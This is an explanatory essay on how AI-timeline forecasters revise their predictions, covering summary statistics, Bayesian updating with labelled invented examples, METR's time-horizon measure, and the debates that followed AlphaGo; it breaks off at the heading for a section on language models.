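# How forecasters change their AI timelines, from AlphaGo to 2026

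## What an AI timeline is and how evidence should change it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most common level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it slightly differently. Some instead forecast transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecast like this depends partly on judgement, and people who publish timelines keep revising them, by anything from a year or two to decades.

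To judge whether a revision was reasonable, a reader has to know which event the forecast was about, what the forecaster believed beforehand, and how far the new evidence should have shifted that belief. Working out the last of these takes some simple mathematics.

### Median, mode and "10% by 2035"

A forecaster's AI timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive, with some chance for 2027, some for 2028, and so on, and a share left over for "much later" and "never". People usually summarize this distribution as a single year, which can be chosen in several ways. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines the modal year as the single most likely year for the milestone and the median as the date by which there is a 50% chance that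 it has arrived. A forecaster can instead give the chance by a fixed date, such as "10% by 2035".

A forecast's modal year, its median year and its chance of AGI by a given date can each change while the other two stay the same. One invented forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2028, 3% in each year from 2029 to 2035 and 2% in each year from 2036 to 2045, with the other 49% left for later dates or never. The mode is 2028, the chance by the end of 2035 is 31%, and the median is mid-2045, seventeen years after the mode. Moving eight points from 2028 to 2032 makes the mode four years later without changing the other two figures. If the ten points on 2036–2040 in the original forecast are instead spread evenly over 2029–2035, the chance by 2035 rises to 41%, and the mode and median stay the same. Taking ten points from "later or never" in the original forecast and spreading them evenly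 over 2036–2045 changes only the median, which moves to spring 2042.

The same thing happens in real forecasts. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought in 2021 that transformative AI had a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. By July 2022, he had raised the 2036 figure to roughly 20% and moved his median to about 2050. This nearly doubled the probability that matters to someone planning for the next fifteen years, while the median, about four decades away, moved ten years earlier.

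A forecaster's published median can depend heavily on guesswork. Between 2018 and early 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, raised his chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%. When the AI Futures Project later graphed his medians, it had to guess the rest of the curve. It guessed 2070 for the earlier forecast and 2050 for the later one, so a rise of ten percentage points moved the median by twenty years. Each year far out in the distribution carries little probability, so a small change in probability can move a late median by many years. Long timelines therefore tend to look less stable than short ones when people quote them as dates.

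A forecaster's model takes in guesses about inputs such as the growth of computing power and produces a distribution of dates for a milestone. The forecaster may not believe that output. An all-things-considered forecast is what the person believes after adjusting for the model's flaws and for whatever else they know, including what other people think. In January 2026 Lifland put his own median for one milestone about a year and a half later than his model's. For a harder milestone he put it about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's progress was too slow in the final stage. Since a forecaster's belief and model output can differ by years on the same day, comparing last year's belief with this year's model output doesn't reliably show how much the forecaster's view has changed.

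### The event has to be the same

Two people can give different years without disagreeing if they have different events in mind. In November 2023, *AI Timelines* tried to prevent this by asking three forecasters how long it would be until AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch gave 40. Because all three answered the same question, the gap between 4 and 40 is a real disagreement. These forecasts are for when AI will be *able* to do the jobs, and employers could take years longer to hand them over.

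By late 2026 the list of candidate events had grown long. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026): the first AI system with a particular set of abilities, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when humans stop taking part in AI research, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A forecaster could reasonably expect any two of these to be years apart.

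A single forecaster's estimates over time may also refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a November 2020 figure about the point of no return and a November 2023 figure about remote jobs. His 2018 figure came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that, the group concedes, might resolve before AGI by the group's own stricter definition. These are the best records available, and the broad trend in them is probably real. But a shift of a year or so between two entries could come from a change in the question rather than in his view.

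### Time horizon

None of these milestones has arrived, so forecasters look for measurable signs of progress toward them. Since 2025, many have relied on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the system should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%, so it is shorter.

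A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the AI works, since it usually finishes much faster. The estimates are also imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts built on the measure, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it captures performance on benchmarks and greatly overstates what AI can do in messy real research. METR has tried to narrow that gap. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,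 2026) presented new evaluations, including much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster also has to assume how the trend will change, and that assumption can affect the date more than the measurement does. METR's note gives the example of a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the horizon gets. Reasonable-looking values of that parameter give dates from 2028 to 2050 for the first Automated Coder, an AI so good that a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

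### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

Suppose then that a forecaster has named the milestone and written down a distribution, and something happens. How far should the forecast move? Bayes' rule gives the answer. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is how likely it is averaged across all the hypotheses. The evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis if P(E | H) is greater than P(E), and lowers it if P(E | H) is smaller.

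The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster isn't sure how many scientific breakthroughs AGI still requires. She gives a 20% probability to "few", 50% to "some" and 30% to "many". She thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if few breakthroughs remain, 20% if some do and 5% if many do. Averaging these chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, gives an overall forecast of 21.5%.

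Researchers then try something hard, perhaps getting a program to win a game that experts think machines won't master for another decade. Many thought this about Go before the program AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016. She gives the researchers a 60% chance of success if few breakthroughs remain, 40% if some do and 20% if many do. Her overall estimate is 38%, so success would surprise her but hardly shock her.

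| Breakthroughs remaining | Belief before | Chance of success | Belief after success | Belief after failure | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 20% | 60% | 31.6% | 12.9% | 50% |
| Some | 50% | 40% | 52.6% | 48.4% | 20% |
| Many | 30% | 20% | 15.8% | 38.7% | 5% |

If the attempt succeeds, her chance of AGI by 2035 rises from 21.5% to 27.1%. If it fails, the chance drops to 18.1%.

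The rise may look small for a surprising result because she had put half her belief in "some", which barely moves. That hypothesis gave the result a 40% chance, almost exactly the overall figure. Nearly all the change is a shift of probability from "many" to "few". The result had a 60% chance under "few" and a 20% chance under "many", so the likelihood ratio between them is three. She went from thinking "many" one and a half times as likely as "few" to thinking "few" twice as likely as "many". If the ratio had been one, she would have had no reason to change the relative odds of the two, however famous the result became.

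With the same starting beliefs, she would make a big revision only if the result was very unlikely under the pessimistic hypotheses. If the chances of success under the three hypotheses were 30%, 5% and 1%, success would raise her forecast to about 40%. Her forecast still couldn't exceed 50%, the probability she would give if she were certain that few breakthroughs remained. To go higher, she would also have to raise that probability, for instance because the result attracted so much money that the remaining breakthroughs would come sooner. A real forecaster who moves a long way after one result has often changed both her estimate of how many breakthroughs remain and her view of how soon they will come, and it helps to know which change contributed more.

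The table also illustrates a constraint that people often break without noticing. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, has to equal the prior. Before the attempt, our forecaster sees a 38% chance that her forecast will rise by 5.61 points and a 62% chance that it will fall by 3.44. Multiplying each change by its chance gives +2.13 and −2.13, which cancel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this constraint conservation of expected evidence in an August 2007 essay, and the short proof in the LessWrong wiki's *Conservation of expected evidence* holds for any hypothesis and any observation. If our forecaster expected her forecast to rise on average, she should have raised it already.

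Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the logic of witch trials in 1631. The trials treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, because witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. Forecasters make a similar mistake if they would have shortened their timelines had the attempt succeeded but don't lengthen them when it fails.

The constraint applies only to the average revision, so our forecaster can consistently think it more likely than not that her next revision will be downwards. The rarer result, which could take her to 40%, makes the odds even more skewed, with a 91% chance that nothing happens and she slips to 19.7%. A forecaster who watched for several such results in turn would probably lower the forecast repeatedly, with a small chance of one large increase. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*,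 argues that this sort of skew is common, and that forecasters who try to get ahead of it by going straight to 0 or 1 turn out overconfident. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that someone is reasoning badly, and the total amount of movement is a better indicator.

### Quiet years

Lewis's main example of skew is an event that could happen at any time before a deadline. Each day that passes without the event leaves less time for it to happen. For AI timelines, this means the median can move later even if forecasters learn only that AI hasn't arrived yet.

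Another invented forecaster spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the twenty years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2045, so his median is the start of 2036. If five years pass without AGI, he spreads the probability evenly over the remaining fifteen, and his median moves two and a half years later, to mid-2038. The probability he gives to AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 50% to 33%.

The later date follows from his original forecast, so it doesn't mean he has lost confidence in AI, though a newspaper could report it that way. He always thought there was a 25% chance that AGI would come in those first five years, on average in mid-2028, and a 75% chance that it wouldn't, in which case his average date would become mid-2038. The average of those two dates, weighted by their chances, is the start of 2036, which was his original average. The median is also closer than it was, at seven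 and a half years away instead of ten.

The size of the effect depends on the shape of the distribution. If he thought AGI had the same 6.7% chance of arriving in every year until it arrived, his median would always be about ten years away, so each year without AGI would push the date back by a full year. If he had put all his probability between 2034 and 2037, five years without AGI from 2026 would not change his forecast, because he never expected it in those years.

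The drift is easy to miss over short periods. A commenter on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years. In a typical week, that person's estimate changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It changes by more than one point only in the week of the catastrophe, if it happens.

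A forecaster can therefore revise a timeline without changing its median. Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for AGI in December 2022 and again in January 2025. Unless he had put almost no probability on AGI arriving in 2023 or 2024, the passing of those years without it should have moved his median slightly later, so he had probably revised his forecast toward earlier dates for some other reason.

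### What makes people revise

Apart from the calendar, four kinds of cause turn up when forecasters explain why they changed their timelines.

The simplest kind of evidence is a result, in which an AI system does something that was more likely under some hypotheses than others. Lifland moved his median to about 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. How far a result should move someone depends on what they expected, so the same report can shift some people by years and others hardly at all. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, his piece on a November 2026 METR report, that he had made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones.

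The absence of an expected result is also evidence, as the failure column of the table shows, but it is easy to miss unless people look for it. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra said she had been surprised for some years by how few good products companies had built on language models, and that 2023 looked roughly like what she had pictured for 2021. This suggested to her that turning impressive abilities into useful work is slow, which counts against very short timelines. Kokotajlo agreed that the products were late but drew a weaker conclusion. He thought much of the delay came from making products that suit ordinary consumers, and that an AI company could put the same abilities to use faster in-house. In Bayesian terms, they had seen the same evidence but disagreed about P(E | H), and the missing products alone could not settle that disagreement.

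A forecaster may also change their timeline after finding a mistake in their own work. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their timelines model. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case directly, because it takes the forecaster's numbers as given and a correction changes them. Something like conservation of expected evidence should still hold, so a forecaster who expects the next corrections to move their date later, on average, should move it later today.

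Finally, forecasters can update on other people's opinions. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but he thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. This can be good reasoning. If well-informed people are more likely to believe in short timelines when short timelines are true, their belief is evidence. Its strength depends on what they know that he doesn't. If they formed their view from the same benchmark scores he has already used, he risks counting those scores twice.

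Forecasters sometimes credit both an argument and new evidence for a change in their timelines. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. He added that he probably found the argument convincing only because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions.

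## AlphaGo and the revisions of 2016 and 2017

For decades AI researchers expected Go to be the board game that computers would take longest to win. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They also quote the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go. Computers did it in nineteen years, and some people gave the early win as one reason to expect AGI sooner. Whether it was a good reason depends on why the win came so early.

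### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, first beat a professional Go player in October 2015, winning all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 with the paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which described it as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Fan was well below the world's best players, but in March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul.

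In January 2017 an improved version, known as AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 at Wuzhen in China. Edward Tsang, in *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), called the win emphatic but thought it only a small step towards AGI.

Then in October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that after three days of training it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, which they trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. They also rated all four versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning:

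| Version | Best-known opponent | Trained on human games | Hardware when rated | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs (graphics chips) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, May 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master, 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

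### How the program chose a move

A Go program has to look ahead, but it can't examine every possible continuation. AlphaGo used two neural networks to decide which ones to examine. The policy network took a board position and gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of expert human players, then improved it through reinforcement learning, in which the network played games and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games the policy network had played against itself.

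During a match, the program ran a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time and keeps a record of how each went. In AlphaGo Zero's version, the search follows whichever move a in position s has the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. P is the probability that the network gave the move before the search began, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries moves with a high P early. Each further try shrinks the bonus U, so the choice gradually comes to depend more on Q. After many runs, the program tends to play the move it has tried most often.

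AlphaGo Zero used a single network to choose moves and judge positions, and DeepMind used the search to train it. Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so DeepMind adjusted the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict the winner of each game. It then ran the search again with the improved network, which produced better games to learn from, and repeated this through 4.9 million games in three days. Search also made the final program much stronger. The trained network alone, playing its most probable move each time, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui, and adding search raised the rating to 5,185.

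Neural networks, reinforcement learning and tree search all existed before AlphaGo. DeepMind mainly contributed the value network and a way of combining them. Much of the later argument about AGI timelines was over whether AlphaGo's use of existing techniques was evidence for or against short timelines.

### What people had expected

The Fan Hui result surprised many AI researchers. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from several of them. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but hadn't expected it so soon. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said many experts hadn't expected it within the next decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had made a similar forecast in *Wired*.

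Others had expected it much sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gathered their forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute published the day before the Lee Sedol match. Brundage recalled asking Michael Bowling in 2015 how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, who had built the program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. He was off by only one year. Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion on the question, so the claim that "experts" had expected another decade came from a few people's remarks.

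### MIRI's revision

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, works on making very capable AI systems safe. In the spring of 2017, between the Lee Sedol match and AlphaGo Zero, its senior staff said they now considered shorter timelines more likely. They gave four reasons in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

Three of the reasons were about people and money. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably enter the field. AGI was attracting more scholarly attention, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab had made it their stated goal. The groups associated with AGI were also showing clearer signs of profitability. The fourth reason was AlphaGo, which suggested to MIRI's staff that beating top humans in domains like Go was easier than they might have expected, even without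 new conceptual breakthroughs. They therefore lowered their estimate of how many significant breakthroughs it would take to rival humans in other domains.

They thought the important development was that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as hard for humans as professional Go. They explained in a footnote that they didn't regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance over earlier methods. If hard problems usually need new ideas, the time to AGI depends on how fast people have those ideas, which nobody knows how to predict. But if old ideas with much more computing power are often enough, some of the remaining problems may need only money and engineering.

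More talent and money should make the remaining breakthroughs arrive sooner, while AlphaGo changed MIRI's estimate of how many remained. MIRI didn't say how much each of the four reasons contributed to the revision, so AlphaGo may account for most of it or very little.

The size of the revision is also unclear, because MIRI's researchers published no figures. They disagreed among themselves, but on average they gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not having arrived by, for example, 2035. A move from 15% to 25% would fit that description, and so would one from 35% to 42%. The revision is therefore nearly impossible to score, even after 2035.

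The revision changed MIRI's plans. If AGI comes soon, few important new organizations will enter the field before it arrives, so MIRI's staff put more weight on their relationships with existing ones, especially OpenAI and DeepMind. They also expected an early AGI to have more in common with the machine learning of 2017, which changed what research was worth doing. They planned to spend the year exploring new safety ideas and to keep that work private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, cut back on management and public communication to spend more time on research.

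MIRI said it had already been moving in these directions and was now doing so more quickly and confidently. A moderate change in probability can affect plans this much because safety research has to be finished before AGI arrives. An organization may reasonably plan around the early dates even if it thinks later ones more likely.

MIRI's staff wrote that within a few months Go programs had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. That is about right, but it covers only the top of the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, looked at the whole range for the research group AI Impacts. Go programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in about 2017, so the full crossing took about thirty years. Someone using Go to predict how quickly AI will pass humans at another task could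 get an answer of months or decades, depending on whether they start from the weakest professionals or from beginners.

### Brundage's case for a smaller update

Brundage had argued a year earlier that AlphaGo was impressive but should have amazed people at least slightly less than it did. He reasoned that one can infer progress in algorithms from a result only after allowing for the hardware, data and effort behind it, and for the trend it belongs to.

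Brundage wrote most about hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's paper ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program he could find. A smaller version with 48 processors and one GPU was only slightly stronger than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Across DeepMind's tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or roughly from amateur to professional level. So the gap between the largest AlphaGo and Crazy Stone reflected both a better method and a much bigger computer.

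The other adjustments were less exact. AlphaGo had learned from a large set of human games on the KGS Go server, and Brundage couldn't tell how much of its strength came from them. Fifteen to twenty people had worked on it, including Go experts, while Facebook's rival program had a team of one or two. Go programs with neural networks had also been improving quickly in the months before the announcement. Brundage thought AlphaGo had perhaps arrived a few years ahead of schedule, but that forecasters should have expected something like it once a company put this much effort and hardware into the problem.

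His adjustments affect the likelihood ratio. The invented forecaster of the previous section thought the game-playing program was three times as likely to succeed if few breakthroughs remained before AGI as if many did, and its success raised her chance of AGI by 2035 from 21.5% to 27.1%. If she had instead studied Yamashita's trend and known how much Google was spending, she might have given the program a 70% chance if few breakthroughs remained, 60% if some did and 50% if many did, since a big enough computer might win at Go in any of these worlds. The ratio between "few" and "many" drops from 3 to 1.4, and success raises her forecast only to 23.3%. Failure would have changed her forecast more, lowering it to 18.9%. Someone who expected AlphaGo to win would likewise have learned more from a defeat than from a victory.

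This argument doesn't quite contradict MIRI's revision, because the two relied on different evidence. Hardware and effort explain much of why a computer beat a Go champion in 2016, so the ratio for that event is modest. But the evidence could instead be that mostly familiar methods were sufficient to beat a Go champion, given enough hardware and effort, and then the hardware is part of the finding. Someone who believed that Go required a new idea about intuition or strategy should have been surprised however many GPUs DeepMind used. Brundage accepted this, writing that people should still take AlphaGo as a sign that deep reinforcement learning scales to larger hardware and more data, and that expert effort can solve problems that had looked very hard.

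They would still have disagreed about how widely the lesson applies. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Few other jobs are like that. Brundage distinguished between a general method for building narrow systems and a method for building general systems, and thought progress on the first didn't imply much progress on the second. MIRI's staff lowered their estimate of the breakthroughs needed "in other domains" because of AlphaGo, without saying which domains or why. I think that step needs an argument, since the inference from Go to AGI depends on it.

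Brundage also wrote down in advance which results should change people's minds. A win against Lee Sedol should raise their confidence that deep reinforcement learning scales, and a loss would suggest that it handles some kinds of thinking less well. Confidence should also rise if self-play alone was enough, or if the same sort of networks became superhuman at other games. All three of the results that should raise confidence came within 21 months. AlphaGo beat Lee, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and in December 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the same algorithm reached superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training, given only the rules.

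AlphaGo Zero also weakened the hardware explanation, at least for the later versions. Thompson and colleagues found that Elo ratings in Go rose by about 246 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, matching AlphaGo Zero's rating would take roughly 200 million times as much computing power as matching AlphaGo Fan's, but AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited the gains in efficiency to better hardware and, more recently, to better algorithms.

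But much of the computing had moved from the match to the training. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move of its 4.9 million practice games. At around 200 moves a game, that comes to more than twelve years of computing time on one machine. DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines running at once to finish in three days, so Brundage's advice to look at the computer as well as the algorithm still held.

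### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what one game can show

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as evidence in a debate he had had in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued about whether a single AI project could go very quickly from modest ability to overwhelming the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into an AI's architecture, or design, could produce such a jump. Hanson thought ability came mostly from accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, which no single team could build. They were debating how fast AI would improve near the end of its development, not when AGI would arrive, but the answer affects timelines. If AGI needs thousands of separate parts, it is probably further off than if it needs a few good ideas.

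During the Seoul match, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that events had supported his side of the debate, because one company had a big insight and jumped ahead. As far as he knew, it had taken very little from existing Go programs and hadn't needed to trade components with other firms. He also thought AI would spend little time near human level in any field, and joked that programs had been roughly as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". After AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note admitting that this surprised him, and that the period in which a program is superhuman but still beatable might be longer than he had thought.

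AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge, which was supposed to prevent sudden gains, and had built a better player with a simpler design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI improving its own design. He granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but argued that if progress had to be slow and piecemeal even with general intelligence, it shouldn't look like this without it.

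He also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. The result can still favour his view over Hanson's if it was even less likely on Hanson's. But when a result surprises both sides, it may be better evidence for a third view that neither defended. One such view was that fairly simple systems keep improving with more computing power, without any single brilliant insight or self-improvement.

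Hanson replied within days that he had never denied that powerful general tools exist. Computer science already had plenty, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which are simple, apply to many problems and far outperform people at what they do. He was glad to add AlphaGo Zero to the list, but one more such tool told him little about how many AGI would need. He argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and spend most of their effort on the complications. The relevant evidence would be how complex our *broadest* capable systems are, and a Go program isn't broad.

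He had made a related argument in 2016 by comparing firms with countries. A small team can transform one product with a single innovation, but a national economy grows steadily because it includes many products. A Go program is like a product, whereas AGI would have to cover nearly as many tasks as an economy. He thought AI progress had been slow when averaged over all those tasks, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

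Readers of the exchange objected that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence. They said AlphaGo Zero was more than an extra tool, because its design replaced a lot of specialized Go knowledge that earlier programs needed. That seems right, and it should have shifted Hanson's view a little. The result was less likely if intelligence is mostly accumulated detail, because removing detail should then usually make a program worse. But Hanson was also right that Go is an unusually easy domain in which to do without such detail, since its rules are short and self-play supplies unlimited data. An observer who started halfway between the two men should have moved towards Yudkowsky, but not very far.

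In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said his view would shift further if he saw examples of large, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. One of the readers proposed another test well suited to this dispute: whether AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

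### Why AlphaGo could not settle the matter

In October 2017, the month of AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky also published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". It opens with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

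He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because every sign will be open to dispute. Even people at the front of a field often can't see how close it is to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and by the time it feels easy it will be too late for a warning. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

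Yudkowsky took AlphaGo to mean that existing techniques went further towards generality than he had thought, and that human learning was less special. But anyone could answer that Go had just turned out to be easier than it looked, as chess had when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo* made nearly the same objection, arguing that when programs beat checkers and chess champions, people could equally have said that search was the key to intelligence and that only engineering remained.

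As with Cotra and Kokotajlo's disagreement over the missing AI products, the result alone couldn't show which side had interpreted it correctly. That would require comparing how AI developed in many civilizations to see how often a Go champion loses ten years before AGI, and we can observe only our own.

So far the prediction has held up. Some people saw chess, Go, the Turing test and creating art as tests that would show AGI was close. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has now passed these tests, but most people have not concluded that AGI is close. This is weaker support than it seems, because the tests may have been poor ones, in which case people were right not to react. Yudkowsky's argument is also narrower than its title may suggest. He was explaining why no event will make *everyone* agree, but an event can still be good evidence for a particular forecaster, as he thought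 AlphaGo was for him.

### Which readings held up

MIRI and Brundage had both claimed that known methods would keep working at larger scale, and the claim held up well. AlphaZero confirmed it for board games within a year, and large language models, which predict text, later confirmed it far beyond board games. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-3. A simple, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power was beating many specialized programs. This is close to the test that Hanson's reader had proposed, and the result went against Hanson. Yudkowsky later said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity was needed to produce systems that generalize.

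But the systems that became general learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had been striking because it learned without human examples. Hanson's belief in the value of accumulated human knowledge looks better on this point than Yudkowsky's dismissal of it. Several companies have also built language models of similar ability, so the picture of one laboratory leaping far ahead fits Go better than it fits what followed. AlphaZero's learning method was general, but each trained network stayed narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network that has learned chess can't play Go well.

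DeepMind's account gives AlphaGo a larger role. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) traces a line from AlphaGo to AlphaProof. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search, and helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He adds that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some of the same techniques. Hassabis runs DeepMind and has reason to see its history as a single path. But he also expects AGI to need Gemini's broad model of the world and specialized tools as well as AlphaGo's search and planning, so on his account AlphaGo supplied one of several ingredients.

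Brundage's distinction between general methods and general systems has probably held up best. He wrote in 2016 that general systems had "yet to have" their AlphaGo moment and were the area to watch. He also found it difficult to say whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant that was highly competent with language, trained partly on Google's massive datasets with the latest deep learning methods.

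## Large language models and the revisions of 2020 to 2024

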